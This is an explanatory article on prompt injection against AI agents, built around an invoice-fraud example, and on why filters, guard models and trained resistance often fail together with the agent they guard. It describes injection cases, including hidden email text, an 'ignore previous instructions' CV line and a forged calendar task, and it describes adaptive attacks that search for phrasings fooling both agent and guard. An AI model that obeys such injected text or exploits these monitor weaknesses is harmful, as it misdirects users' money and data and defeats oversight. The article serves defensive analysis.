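# Protecting AI agents from manipulation with checks the attacker cannot reach

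## How AI agents are manipulated, and what a check relies on

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it send messages, move money, change files or run programs. Firms use agents to sort email, search the web, write software and handle paperwork. Much of that work involves text from strangers, who can write it to steer the agent. The best-known way of doing this is prompt injection, in which an attacker puts text where a model will read it, written to make the model follow the attacker instead of its user.

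Firms respond by adding checks. They put a filter in front of the model, ask a person to approve the action, or limit what the agent may do. Some of these checks fail along with the agent because they rely on the same text, model or screen, which the attacker has already manipulated. Others rely on something the attacker cannot reach, such as a phone number the firm wrote down years ago.

### One stream of text

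*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 128 papers, describes an agent as a language model with a memory, a set of tools and an environment in which the tools work. Some tools fetch information (search the web, open a file) and others change something (send an email, run a command). The AI company Anthropic defines agents more briefly as "models using tools in a loop" (quoted in Raghavan and Schneier, 2025, *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*).

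An AI agent runs in a loop. Software around the model combines the developer's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, with the user's request, and the model continues the text. If the continuation has the form of a tool call, such as one to open the newest email, the software runs the tool, appends the result, and runs the model again on the longer text. After a few rounds, the developer's instructions, the user's request, two emails, a web page and the results of several tools are all in one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model takes in and produces. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* contrasts this with early chat systems, where a conversation had only two parties, the user and the AI.

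Developers label the parts of a model's input with markers before the user's turn and before a tool's reply, and some also wrap outside content in tags. But the markers are tokens too, and the model has no equivalent of the permissions that an operating system keeps for each file. Raghavan and Schneier describe ways around the obvious fixes. Attackers can include delimiters in their own text, and they can claim a higher rank if developers rank instructions by source. Memory makes the problem worse, because a summary of a conversation may well repeat an attacker's sentence.

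A language model computes which token is likely to come next, given all the tokens so far. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, pointed out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the model does not handle data and instructions separately at any stage. A command in an email therefore shifts the prediction in the same way as a command from the user. Developers can train a model to give the user's words more weight, which makes attacks less likely to succeed, but this weighting is only a learned tendency. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements by Zverev and colleagues in which neither careful prompting nor further training reliably produced a usable separation between data and instructions.

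### Commands and false facts

Security researchers distinguish two routes for an injected command. Direct prompt injection places the command in the user's own turn, for instance when an attacker controls part of what the user submits. Indirect prompt injection places it in content that the agent fetches while working, so the attacker needs no access to the system. David C describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview, and the model may comply.

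The user often has no way to notice the manipulation. UT Austin's lecture slides *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta* describe a case in which a user asks a model to summarize new mail. One message looks like a missed-delivery notice, but its source code also contains a block of text that the model reads and the mail program never displays. The hidden text tells the model to delete as many files as possible and not to mention it.

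Real attacks have become less crude than this. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It reads like an ordinary follow-up to a restructuring meeting, with a list of action items. Partway through, it claims that the reader's assistant has full authorisation to retrieve employee profiles and should submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system". When a user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails for information about a new employee process, the attack worked half the time. The share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal is called the attack success rate. OpenAI concludes that recognising such an email is about as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context.

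An attacker may not need to give the agent a command. Kim and colleagues list "malicious data injection" separately from prompt injection. In this attack, the attacker supplies a false value and the agent uses it in a sensitive operation. Their examples are a malicious software package and an attacker's figures for sensitive financial parameters. The agent still does what its user asked, but with the attacker's data.

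### An invoice for 4,800 pounds

For example, a small firm might use an AI assistant to pay its suppliers. The assistant can read the accounts mailbox, send payment orders to the bank, and check the supplier file, which lists names, phone numbers and the bank accounts the firm has paid before. The owner tells it to pay this month's invoices. One is a £4,800 invoice from a supplier the firm has used for years, for work the supplier really did. The email with the invoice also contains new bank details, written by an attacker who may have forged the sender's address or broken into the supplier's mailbox.

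The attacker could hide a paragraph in his email that tells the assistant to update the supplier file, pay at once and leave the change out of its report to the owner. This would be indirect prompt injection. Or he could write only that the supplier has moved to another bank, and give the new account number. A filter that looks for instructions to the model would find none in the second email, and an honest supplier that had changed banks might send the same sentence.

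The firm can place a check at three points on the way from the email to the money:

- *What comes in.* Software can inspect the email before the model reads it, or attach a provenance label, a record kept outside the model of where a piece of data came from.
- *What a person approves.* The owner can look at the payment and say yes or no. This works better with a protected display, which the agent cannot draw on, cover or answer, and with binding, which ties the approval to one exact payment and makes it void for any other.
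- *What the system executes.* A program between the assistant and the bank can compare each payment with a rule, for instance that money goes only to accounts in the supplier file.

At each of these points, it is easy to build a check that the attacker can reach. The software that inspects incoming mail may be a second language model that also reads the attacker's email. The owner may approve a summary that the assistant wrote from that email. The payment program may consult a supplier file that the assistant has just updated from the same email.

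A *channel* is a route by which information reaches a component, such as a mailbox, a web page or a tool's reply. The *attack surface* is every place where an attacker can put something that the system will read or use. The *trust path* of a check is everything its verdict relies on, including the data it reads, the software that processes and displays that data, and whoever wrote its rules. A check is a *shared-path check* if the attacker can influence anything on its trust path, and an *independent check* otherwise.

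Suppose the owner is suspicious and replies to the email to ask whether the supplier has really changed banks. An attacker inside the supplier's mailbox can read the question and answer yes. So can an attacker who forged the message, if he set the return address to his own. However good the owner's judgement is, the reply adds no evidence, because it comes through a channel the attacker controls. Ringing the number in the email's signature is no better. Ringing the number already on file does add evidence, because that check relies on the supplier file, the telephone network and whoever picks up at the supplier's office, and an attacker who controls only the email can't tamper with any of these.

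"Only the email" matters in that sentence because a check is independent only with respect to a specified attacker. The phone call stops being independent if the assistant can edit the supplier file, since someone who steers the assistant can then change the number. The call also doesn't protect against a dishonest clerk in the supplier's accounts office, who would answer the phone himself.

Narisetty and colleagues set out the assumptions about the attacker that are now common in research on agents. The attacker controls the content of at least one channel that the agent reads, knows the design of the system including its defences, and can keep adjusting his text until it works. He does not control the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) or the software that enforces the rules. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence it faces is an *adaptive attack*, and it is a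 much harder test than a fixed list of known tricks. Researchers usually also treat the user's own words as trustworthy, but Narisetty and colleagues caution that this can be wrong. If the user copies the text of the invoice into his request, the request will contain the attacker's account number.

### Telephone tones and database queries

The telephone network had a similar problem in the 1960s. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) recounts that anyone who played a 2,600-hertz tone into an AT&T pay phone could call for free. John Draper found that a plastic whistle from a cereal box made the right sound, and other callers imitated the tones that signalled a coin dropping into the phone. AT&T could change the tones, complicate them or try to keep them secret, but none of this fixed the problem, because the network's commands travelled on the same line as the callers' voices.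 The telephone industry later moved its signalling to a separate channel, so callers could no longer control the network with sounds.

Databases had a similar weakness. Programs query a database in a formal language called SQL, and for years many websites built their queries by inserting a visitor's input directly into a command. A site might put the visitor's name between quotation marks and send the resulting command to the database. If the visitor typed a quotation mark followed by an SQL command, the database treated the mark as the end of the name and ran the rest. This is called SQL injection, and David C notes that an innocent-looking field on a web page could let an attacker extract or alter an entire database.

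Parameterised queries solved the problem of SQL injection, which lists of suspicious input had not. The program first sends the database a command with a gap for the visitor's input, and the database fixes the command's structure. The program then fills the gap with the visitor's text, which the database treats as a value whatever characters it contains. According to David C, SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites. Narisetty and colleagues find that structural defences also succeeded where detection failed against two other attacks. These are buffer overflows, in which an attacker's data spill into the part of memory that controls a program, and cross-site scripting, in which a visitor's input ends up as code in a web page.

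Leaving a gap in the prompt for the invoice would not protect the assistant the way a parameterised query protects a database. A parameterised query works because SQL has a grammar, which a program called a parser uses to tell a command from a value with certainty. English has no such grammar. "Please pay within 30 days" is both a fact about the invoice and a request, and the assistant has to understand it to do its job. Developers can mark the invoice as data, but the model interprets the marking by the same process as the invoice. David C therefore considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous, because it leads developers to expect a fix that may never come. His argument is about current language models and does not rule out a future model that can keep instructions and data apart. Raghavan and Schneier limit their claim in a similar way, writing that prompt injection "might be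 unsolvable in today's LLMs".

Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would solve only half of the invoice problem. A parameterised query guarantees that the database treats an account number as data, but not that the number belongs to the supplier. An agent with such a separation would ignore the attacker's hidden commands but could still pay 4,800 pounds into his account.

### Whose authority the agent uses

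In the invoice case, the attacker has no right to move the firm's money, so he gets the assistant, which has that right, to move it for him. Computer scientists call a program in this position a confused deputy. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* introduced the term with a story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare wanted its compiler, a program that translates programmers' code, to record statistics about its use, so the company gave it permission to write files in the system directory where the statistics were kept. Customers who ran the compiler could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer named the billing file, which was in the same directory. He didn't have permission to write there, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the company's billing records with debugging output.

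Hardy considers the obvious patches. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but customers have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse the name of the billing file, but that was not the only sensitive file in its directory, and someone would have to amend the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Hardy argues that the compiler held authority from two sources, the company and the customer, and could not specify which one it was using for a given write. He favours using a capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. A customer would hand over a capability for his own output file, but could not hand over one for the billing file because he would not have one.

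The assistant holds the owner's authority to pay, and the email supplies the account number. The bank receives an ordinary payment order, except that the email's sender chose the destination. David C thinks a language model is a worse case than the compiler, which Tymshare could at least redesign. He calls the model "inherently confusable" and advises developers to limit what a confused model can do. He cites a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022, and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, an assistant that had opened a stranger's email would have only the stranger's rights, so it could draft the payment but not send it.

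That rule is sound, but the assistant's whole job is to pay invoices that come by email, so somebody or something else has to approve the legitimate payments. OpenAI compares an AI agent to a customer-service worker who can grant refunds. His employer expects some customers to deceive him, so the software he uses caps refunds regardless of what they tell him.

Security engineers worked out what such a gate needs in the early 1970s. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it had to reckon with a hostile user who was already running programs on it. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a reference monitor, which compares every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs with a list of what that user may do. He set three requirements:

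1. Nobody can tamper with the monitor. If an attacker can alter it, its verdicts are worthless.
2. It runs every time. Any program that may skip the monitor becomes part of the security machinery, and has to meet the other two requirements itself.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody knows whether it meets the first two.

Anderson shows how a commercial system of the time failed on these counts. The hardware of a Honeywell computer confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it did not confine most of the operating system, even when the operating system was working on a user's behalf. If the operating system itself is considered the monitor, then the monitor had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely, and people had broken into it a number of times.

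For the firm, the monitor would be the program between the assistant and the bank. The assistant must not be able to edit that program or its list of approved accounts, or to reach the bank any other way, such as through a browser where the owner is still logged in to the bank's website. The program should also be short. Comparing an account number with a list takes a few lines of code that a programmer can check in an afternoon, whereas nobody can test a language model on every email an attacker might write.

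The monitor cannot supply the list of who may do what. Anderson assumed that an outside authority had already decided this and that the system identified its users correctly. If a clerk believes the email and adds the new account to the approved ones, a monitor working as designed will allow the payment.

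## Why one manipulation can defeat both the agent and its check

Suppose the firm adds a second language model that reads every email before the assistant does and holds back anything suspicious. The invoice with the new bank details now has to get past two models, but both read the same words, which the attacker chose. How much protection the second model adds depends on how often an email that deceives the assistant also deceives the second model.

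### What a check can share with the agent

The most obvious problem is *shared input*, where the attacker wrote some of what the check reads. The guard model has this problem, and so does an owner who reads the assistant's summary of the email. A program that looks up the account number in the assistant's notes may find it there because the assistant copied it from last week's email, which the attacker also wrote. Shared input can defeat even a check that never makes a mistake. If a ten-line program compares the account number in the email with the one in the attached PDF, the attacker can put the same number in both.

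A check can also have a *shared interpreter*, meaning that it relies on the agent's own model, or a similar one, to interpret the text. The extreme case is a system prompt that tells the agent to watch for malicious instructions. *Parallax* (2026), a paper on agent architecture, objects that such guardrails "share the same computational substrate as the threats", since the model processes the warning and the attack by the same mechanism. A separate guard model is better, but it is still a language model reading hostile text. Narisetty and colleagues cite a warning from OWASP, a software-security organisation, that attackers can inject commands into the guard too.

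Finally, under *shared control*, the agent can alter something the check depends on. The previous section's example was a supplier file that the assistant can edit. Other examples are an approval window that the agent can draw or click, and a bank that sends its confirmation codes to the accounts mailbox, where the assistant can read them and confirm its own payment. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes the same weakness in a system that runs a guardrail inside a protected area of a computer, so that outsiders can verify that the guardrail ran. If the agent can execute its own commands inside that area, it can bypass the guardrail, and the proof provides little assurance.

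Any of these can occur alone. A phone call to a number that the assistant can edit, for instance, has shared control but neither shared input nor a shared interpreter. Anyone who has to judge a check can ask these questions, with a particular attacker in mind:

1. What does the check read, and could the attacker have written any of it, including through the agent's summaries, notes and records?
2. What does the check compare this with, and did that reference exist before the attack or arrive by a route the attacker doesn't control?
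3. What interprets the data? If it is a language model, do texts that fool the agent fool it as well?
4. Can the agent change the rules, the lists, the thresholds or the program that applies them?
5. What draws the screen on which a person sees the request, and what carries the answer back?
6. Does the agent hold a password, key or open session with which it could approve its own action or go around the check?
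7. If the message were forged, what would the check observe that it would not observe if the message were genuine?

The last question matters because a check can be out of the attacker's reach and still be useless. A program that approved payments at random would pass the other six. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) makes the sweeping claim that a control at one layer of an agent cannot detect an attack confined to another. Even if that is too strong, a buyer should ask which attacks a check could detect in principle.

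### What rereading an email is worth

Bayes' rule gives the last question a number. It relates the odds that a message is forged before a check to the odds after the message has passed:

*odds after = odds before × (chance that a forged message passes ÷ chance that a genuine message passes)*

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A pass is good evidence that the message is genuine when the ratio is small, and no evidence when it is 1.

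Suppose that 5% of the emails announcing new bank details are fraudulent, so the odds of fraud are 1 to 19. The owner rereads one of these emails. If the attacker's email looks exactly like one the supplier would have sent, she accepts forged emails at the same rate as genuine ones. The ratio of those rates is 1, so an email she accepts still has a 5% risk of being fraudulent. Reading more slowly or using a cleverer reader doesn't help, because nothing in the text distinguishes the two emails.

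Now she calls the number on file. Suppose the person who answers confirms 98% of genuine changes (because sometimes nobody in the office has heard about the new account) and 1% of forged ones (because a hurried clerk sometimes says yes without checking). Out of 10,000 changes, 500 are forged and 9,500 are genuine. The calls confirm 5 of the forged ones and 9,310 of the genuine ones, so the risk after a confirmation is 5 in 9,315, or about 0.05%. Of the 685 unconfirmed changes, 495 are forged, so a failed call raises the risk from 5% to 72%.

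The same arithmetic applies to a filter that can partly distinguish forged emails from genuine ones. The rates in this table are illustrative.

| Check | Genuine changes that pass | Forged changes that pass | Risk after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the email again | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| Filter, against ordinary forgeries | 90% | 50% | 2.8% |
| Same filter, against forgeries written to pass it | 90% | 99% | 5.5% |
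| Call to the number on file | 98% | 1% | 0.05% |

The filter is useful against ordinary forgeries. But the attacker writes the forgeries, so he can influence the third column. If he revises his emails until they pass more often than genuine ones, which nobody revises to pass the filter, a pass becomes weak evidence that an email is forged.

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of two calls, as if each call cut the risk separately, is valid only if the calls fail for separate reasons. If a fraudster has diverted the supplier's phone line, the second call will reach the same fraudster as the first.

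### Nineteen attacks with nothing to compare

*SIEVE* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of a check that lacked the evidence it needed. The SIEVE defence has two layers. Before the agent starts work, a language model turns the user's request and the list of tools into a graph of expected tool calls, which also records where each value in a call should come from. For example, an amount might come from the user's request, and an address from a named field in an earlier tool's output or from somewhere in a page of free text.

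When the agent proposes an action, ordinary code compares it with the graph and lets an exact match through. A language model, by default the same one that runs the agent, scores every other action on whether it is necessary for the user's task. SIEVE gives this score a weight of 70%, adds ratings for relevance, source and risk, and then approves the action, blocks it or asks the user.

Liang and colleagues tested SIEVE on AgentLure, a benchmark whose attacks are disguised as material for the task at hand. Without a defence, 33.1% of 320 attacks succeeded. With SIEVE, 19 (5.94%) did, and the agent still completed 97.5% of its tasks when not under attack. The researchers inspected all 19 by hand. In each case, the user had asked the agent to carry out a task specified in an outside source, such as an email, a calendar event or a workflow, and the attacker had replaced the genuine task text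 there, leaving SIEVE no original to compare with.

In one of these cases, the user tells the agent to follow the action item in a calendar event called "Introductory Meeting". In the attacker's version of the event, the action item is to share a budget file with an outsider, with permission to edit. The event matches the user's request, so the second layer approves the action.

Liang and colleagues blame missing evidence rather than the model that the agent and its judge shared, and their explanation is convincing. They point out that the agent cannot tell the forged version from the genuine one using what it has seen, and that even the user might not know which is right. A different model would have seen the same event and lacked the same evidence. Liang and colleagues conclude that such cases need an "external trust anchor", meaning an authenticated or independent source.

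SIEVE's first layer has the same limit, even though it reaches its verdicts without a model. Its code can confirm that an account number came from the invoice's account field, but if the attacker wrote the invoice, he also filled in that field.

### When the check fails along with the agent

If the text contains some evidence of manipulation, a second reader can catch what the first one missed. How much this helps depends on how often the two fail together. Suppose 10% of attacks fool the agent and an independent check misses 5% of those. Then 0.5% of attacks get through.

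Now suppose that 40% of the attacks that fool the agent also fool the check for the same reason, perhaps because both models trust anything that looks like a message from the accounts department. The check still misses 5% of the other 60%. In total it misses

*0.40 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.43*

so 43% of the attacks that fool the agent also pass the check, and 4.3% of all attacks get through. That is almost nine times as many as with the independent check.

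Separate test reports for the agent and the check would not show most of this. If the check also misses 5% of the attacks that the agent resists by itself, its overall miss rate is 8.8%. A buyer who reads that the agent fails 10% of the time and the check 8.8% might multiply the two and expect 0.88% of attacks to succeed. The true figure is about five times that, and only testing the agent and the check together would reveal it.

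The formula also suggests that reducing the overlap helps more than fixing the check's other errors. If engineers make the check perfect on every attack that doesn't exploit the shared weakness, the share of attacks that get through drops from 4.3% to 4.0%. If they instead halve the overlap from 40% to 20% and leave the check's other errors alone, it drops from 4.3% to 2.4%.

Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Over 100 attempts, the system with the independent check has about a 39% chance of failing at least once, and the system with the overlapping check has about a 99% chance.

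Real attempts are not fully independent. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, in coding environments. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. Some targets probably resist most variations of an attack while others give way early, so the formula overstates how much repeated attempts help, though they still help the attacker a lot.

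### Programs that failed together

The 40% figure was an assumption. Software engineers studied how much the failures of separately made systems overlap in practice long before language models, because of a method called N-version programming. Several teams write the same program from one specification, the programs run side by side, and the majority decides the output. If the programs fail independently, joint failures should be extremely rare.

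*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption. Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two universities the specification of a small anti-missile program, which decides from radar points whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, a different set for each program so that the tests would not remove faults that the programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

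Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If failures had been independent, at least two programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson rejected independence with a test statistic of 100.51, well above the required 2.33.

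About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found occurred in two or more programs. For example, the specification required a test of whether three points lie on a straight line. Several programmers checked whether the angle at one of the points was zero but forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. The specification was clear, and the programmers had not copied from each other. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder and lead different people to the same mistake.

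Knight and Leveson were careful not to overstate their result. Their experiment covered one problem, with programs of at most about a thousand lines, and they claimed only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless. Supporters of the method still attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

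Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI coding agents from several vendors write programs to the same specification in three programming languages (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*). Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the entrance test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, against 115 expected. Changing the agent or the language did not remove these shared failures. Many programs contained the same geometrical error, computing the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

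Ron and colleagues also formed every possible group of three programs and let each group vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, which they regard as strong support for the method. But a single bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the original average, and voting is very effective against one bad program. It did much less to reduce the errors that the programs had in common. At the 95th percentile, failures fell only from 429 to 419.

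A firm cannot easily prove by testing that two systems fail separately. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming this where the required reliability is very high. A firm that wants its agent and its check to fail separately therefore has good reason to build them on different information, rather than rely on buying them from different suppliers.

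### Language models share their mistakes

Developers train different language models on overlapping text, with similar methods. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared over 350 models on multiple-choice questions and other tasks. For each pair of models, they counted how often the wrong answers matched on questions both models got wrong. In one set of results, the answers matched 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. In another, they matched 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%.

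Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A firm that combines the two best models on the market may therefore get less independence than it hopes for. Models used as graders tended to overrate weaker models, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have made the same error.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts such overlaps into a number of independent votes. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, then they are worth about

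*k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)*

independent judges. Kohli had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and took the majority verdict of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine models worth 2.18 judges. At that correlation no panel could be worth more than about 2.6, however many models it had. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence would predict less than one. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time and not 99.99%.

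People disagree about many of these sentence pairs, so the exact figures won't apply to fraudulent emails. Still, other tasks give similar results. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judge models were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although almost every question was answered correctly by at least one of the 15. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

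Using a checker from a different model family helps somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, measured an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Its panel of 21 judge configurations was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but unlike Kohli's panel, it outperformed each of its members. If a firm must use one model to check another, it should choose a checker from a different developer, but it should not count the two models' judgements as independent opinions.

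### The attacker picks the overlap

None of these measurements used questions chosen to make two models fail together, which is how an attacker chooses his inputs. Suppose that only one phrasing in a thousand fools both the assistant and the guard. Random emails would rarely fool both, but an attacker who knows which models the firm uses can try phrasings on his own copies, where a failure does him almost no harm and alerts nobody. After 3,000 random tries, he has a 95% chance of having found a phrasing that works. He can then send the firm an email with that phrasing, so the firm's risk is higher than one in a thousand.

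An attacker sometimes doesn't need access to the models the defender uses. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) measured how often an injection that hijacked one model on a given task also hijacked another. Injections that worked on GPT-5 worked on the other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for those that worked on DeepSeek-R1, which was less robust. The injections that worked on the most robust model were roughly a subset of those that worked on the weaker ones, so an attacker can develop an injection against the most robust model available and expect it to work on the rest.

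This is a problem for the common practice of saving money by having a small model guard a large one. An email that fools the large model may well fool the small one too. However, the benchmark measured the hijacking of web agents, and a guard that only has to answer "suspicious or not" may behave differently.

Attackers also don't seem to run out of ideas quickly. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest in which the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign of levelling off. Participants could see what had worked on one model and adapt it for another.

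This search does not help the attacker against the phone call. The person at the supplier's office never sees the email, so its wording cannot make her more likely to confirm a forged account. An independent check can still fail, because she may say yes by mistake. But the attacker cannot find her mistakes by testing emails at his desk, or trigger them with the text he controls.

### What a shared-path check is still worth

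Firms still have reason to keep their filters on, because many attackers are careless. They copy an injection from the internet, send it to thousands of addresses and never find out which defences the recipients have. A filter stops many of these attacks and adds only one model call.

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) estimates the benefit of combining markers around untrusted text with a model that looks for injections. In a simulated agent, the combination reduced the success rate of single attack attempts from 62.8% to 6.6%, and the agent still finished 96% of its legitimate tasks. But a simulated attacker who could adapt and try up to 25 times always succeeded.

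That last result is somewhat doubtful because Aljumaily and colleagues assumed that such defences weaken as attempts accumulate. Their experiment with real models partly contradicts this assumption. They tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, in 156 attack episodes for each defence. Markers and a detector reduced the share of episodes in which the model obeyed the attacker from 67% to 12% for the smaller model and from 86% to zero for the larger. However, the attacks came from a fixed list, so the experiment doesn't show how well the defence would work against an attacker who adapts to it, which the next section covers.

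The filter's benefit to the firm depends on who is attacking. Suppose that 400 of the 500 forged changes are crude and that the filter stops all of them. The calls then wrongly confirm about one forged change in 10,000, instead of the five they would confirm without the filter. This improvement takes little effort because the filter and the call fail for different reasons. But the other 100 forgeries are carefully written, and they get past the filter and reach the owner. If she has stopped calling because the filter has a good record, the firm will pay all of them.

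Aljumaily and colleagues' simulation shows a similar pattern. When they added the markers and the detector to a gate with strict rules outside the model, the success rate of single attempts fell from 4% to 0.3%. When the attacker had completely taken over the model, the success rate stayed at 23.1%. The addition also caused about 4.5% of legitimate tasks to fail. A firm can reasonably buy such a filter, as it would a spam filter, as long as it sets its payment limits as though the filter were not there.

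## Filters, guard models and trained resistance under test

Filters and more resistant models usually come with test results, often showing an attack success rate close to zero. In 2025, two groups of researchers repeated such tests with harder attacks and beat most of the defences they tried. Developers have since made their models much harder to hijack, at least in the tests they publish.

### How the defences work

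The defence that needs the fewest resources is a classifier, a small model that scores how closely each incoming text resembles an attack, so that software can hold back any text scoring above a threshold. Meta trained one, PromptGuard, on a large collection of attacks. Another detector, Attention Tracker, measures which parts of the input a language model gives weight to, and flags an attack when the weight moves from the user's instruction to a passage in the data. Both detectors have shared input, meaning that they score text the attacker wrote.

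A firm can also ask a second language model whether a text contains an injection. In a variant called known-answer detection, the software instead gives this guard model a trivial task, such as repeating a secret key while ignoring the text that follows. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has evidently diverted it, and the software flags the text. DataSentinel uses this method with a guard model trained to be especially sensitive to such diversions.

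MELON is a cleverer version of the same idea. It runs the agent's model twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a neutral one to summarise what the tools returned. If both runs make the same tool call, the call probably came from the returned data, since the second run didn't include the user's request. The attacker isn't supposed to know the secret key or the substitute request, but still writes the text that a language model interprets.

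Developers can leave the outside text in place and mark it to indicate how the agent's model should treat it. They can enclose the text in tags, or use spotlighting, in which special delimiters show the model which text to trust. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the model doesn't lose track of the request. These methods have both shared input and a shared interpreter, because the model processes the markers, the request and the attack in one stream.

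Finally, developers can train the model itself. In StruQ, they reserve special tokens to separate the instruction from the data, and ordinary code deletes those tokens from incoming text. They then train the model on examples with and without injected instructions to follow only the instruction in the proper place. Deleting the tokens works a little like a parameterised query, because an attacker can't insert them. But the model has learned to respect the boundary they mark only from examples.

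SecAlign trains a model on pairs of answers to the same contaminated input, one that does the user's task and one that obeys the attacker. It uses direct preference optimisation to make the first more likely and the second less likely. The instruction hierarchy, which OpenAI deployed in GPT-4o mini, trains a model to give the system prompt precedence over lower-ranked text such as a web page. All three methods rely on the model itself to resist manipulation, so they provide no further check if an attack fools it.

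### More than one command

Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, looked at how the developers of StruQ and SecAlign had tested their methods. The developers had relied mainly on a single injected command, which told the model to print a fixed phrase, and had reported attack success rates of 4% or less.

Jia and colleagues used thousands of combinations instead. In their first benchmark, the user gives the model one of seven kinds of language task, such as spotting spam or correcting grammar, and the attacker uses text in the data to give it another. The second benchmark does the same with multiple-choice exam questions. They scored each attack from 0 to 1 by how well the model did the attacker's task. The table lists the score for language tasks first and exam questions second.

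| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Handwritten attack | Computer-optimised attack | Optimised attack adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.52 / 0.46 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| With StruQ | 0.03 / 0.10 | 0.80 / 0.88 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| With SecAlign | 0.06 / 0.14 | 0.24 / 0.72 | 0.46 / 0.88 |

Both defences clearly help against handwritten attacks. Against the adapted attack on the language exercises, SecAlign still gives some protection, while StruQ gives none. The optimised attacks need access to the model's internals, which an outsider has for an open model like Llama but not for a closed one. Jia and colleagues ran these attacks on only 50 and 25 cases to save computing time, so the resulting figures are rough.

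The training also made the models worse at ordinary work. On the language exercises, the undefended model scored 0.65, the StruQ version 0.54 and the SecAlign version 0.48. The developers had missed this because they compared each model with a third one, which the defended and undefended models beat about equally often. When Jia and colleagues compared the defended models with the undefended one directly, StruQ's answers were better only 22% of the time and SecAlign's 36%.

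GPT-4o mini, with its instruction hierarchy, remained useful but resisted attacks very little. Under a handwritten attack that predated the test, it scored 0.68 on the attacker's language exercises and 0.75 on the attacker's exam questions. It scored 0.71 and 0.73 on the users' own exercises, so it worked about as well for the attacker as for the user. The attacker's exercises were harmless, though, and the model might have been more likely to resist a command to move money.

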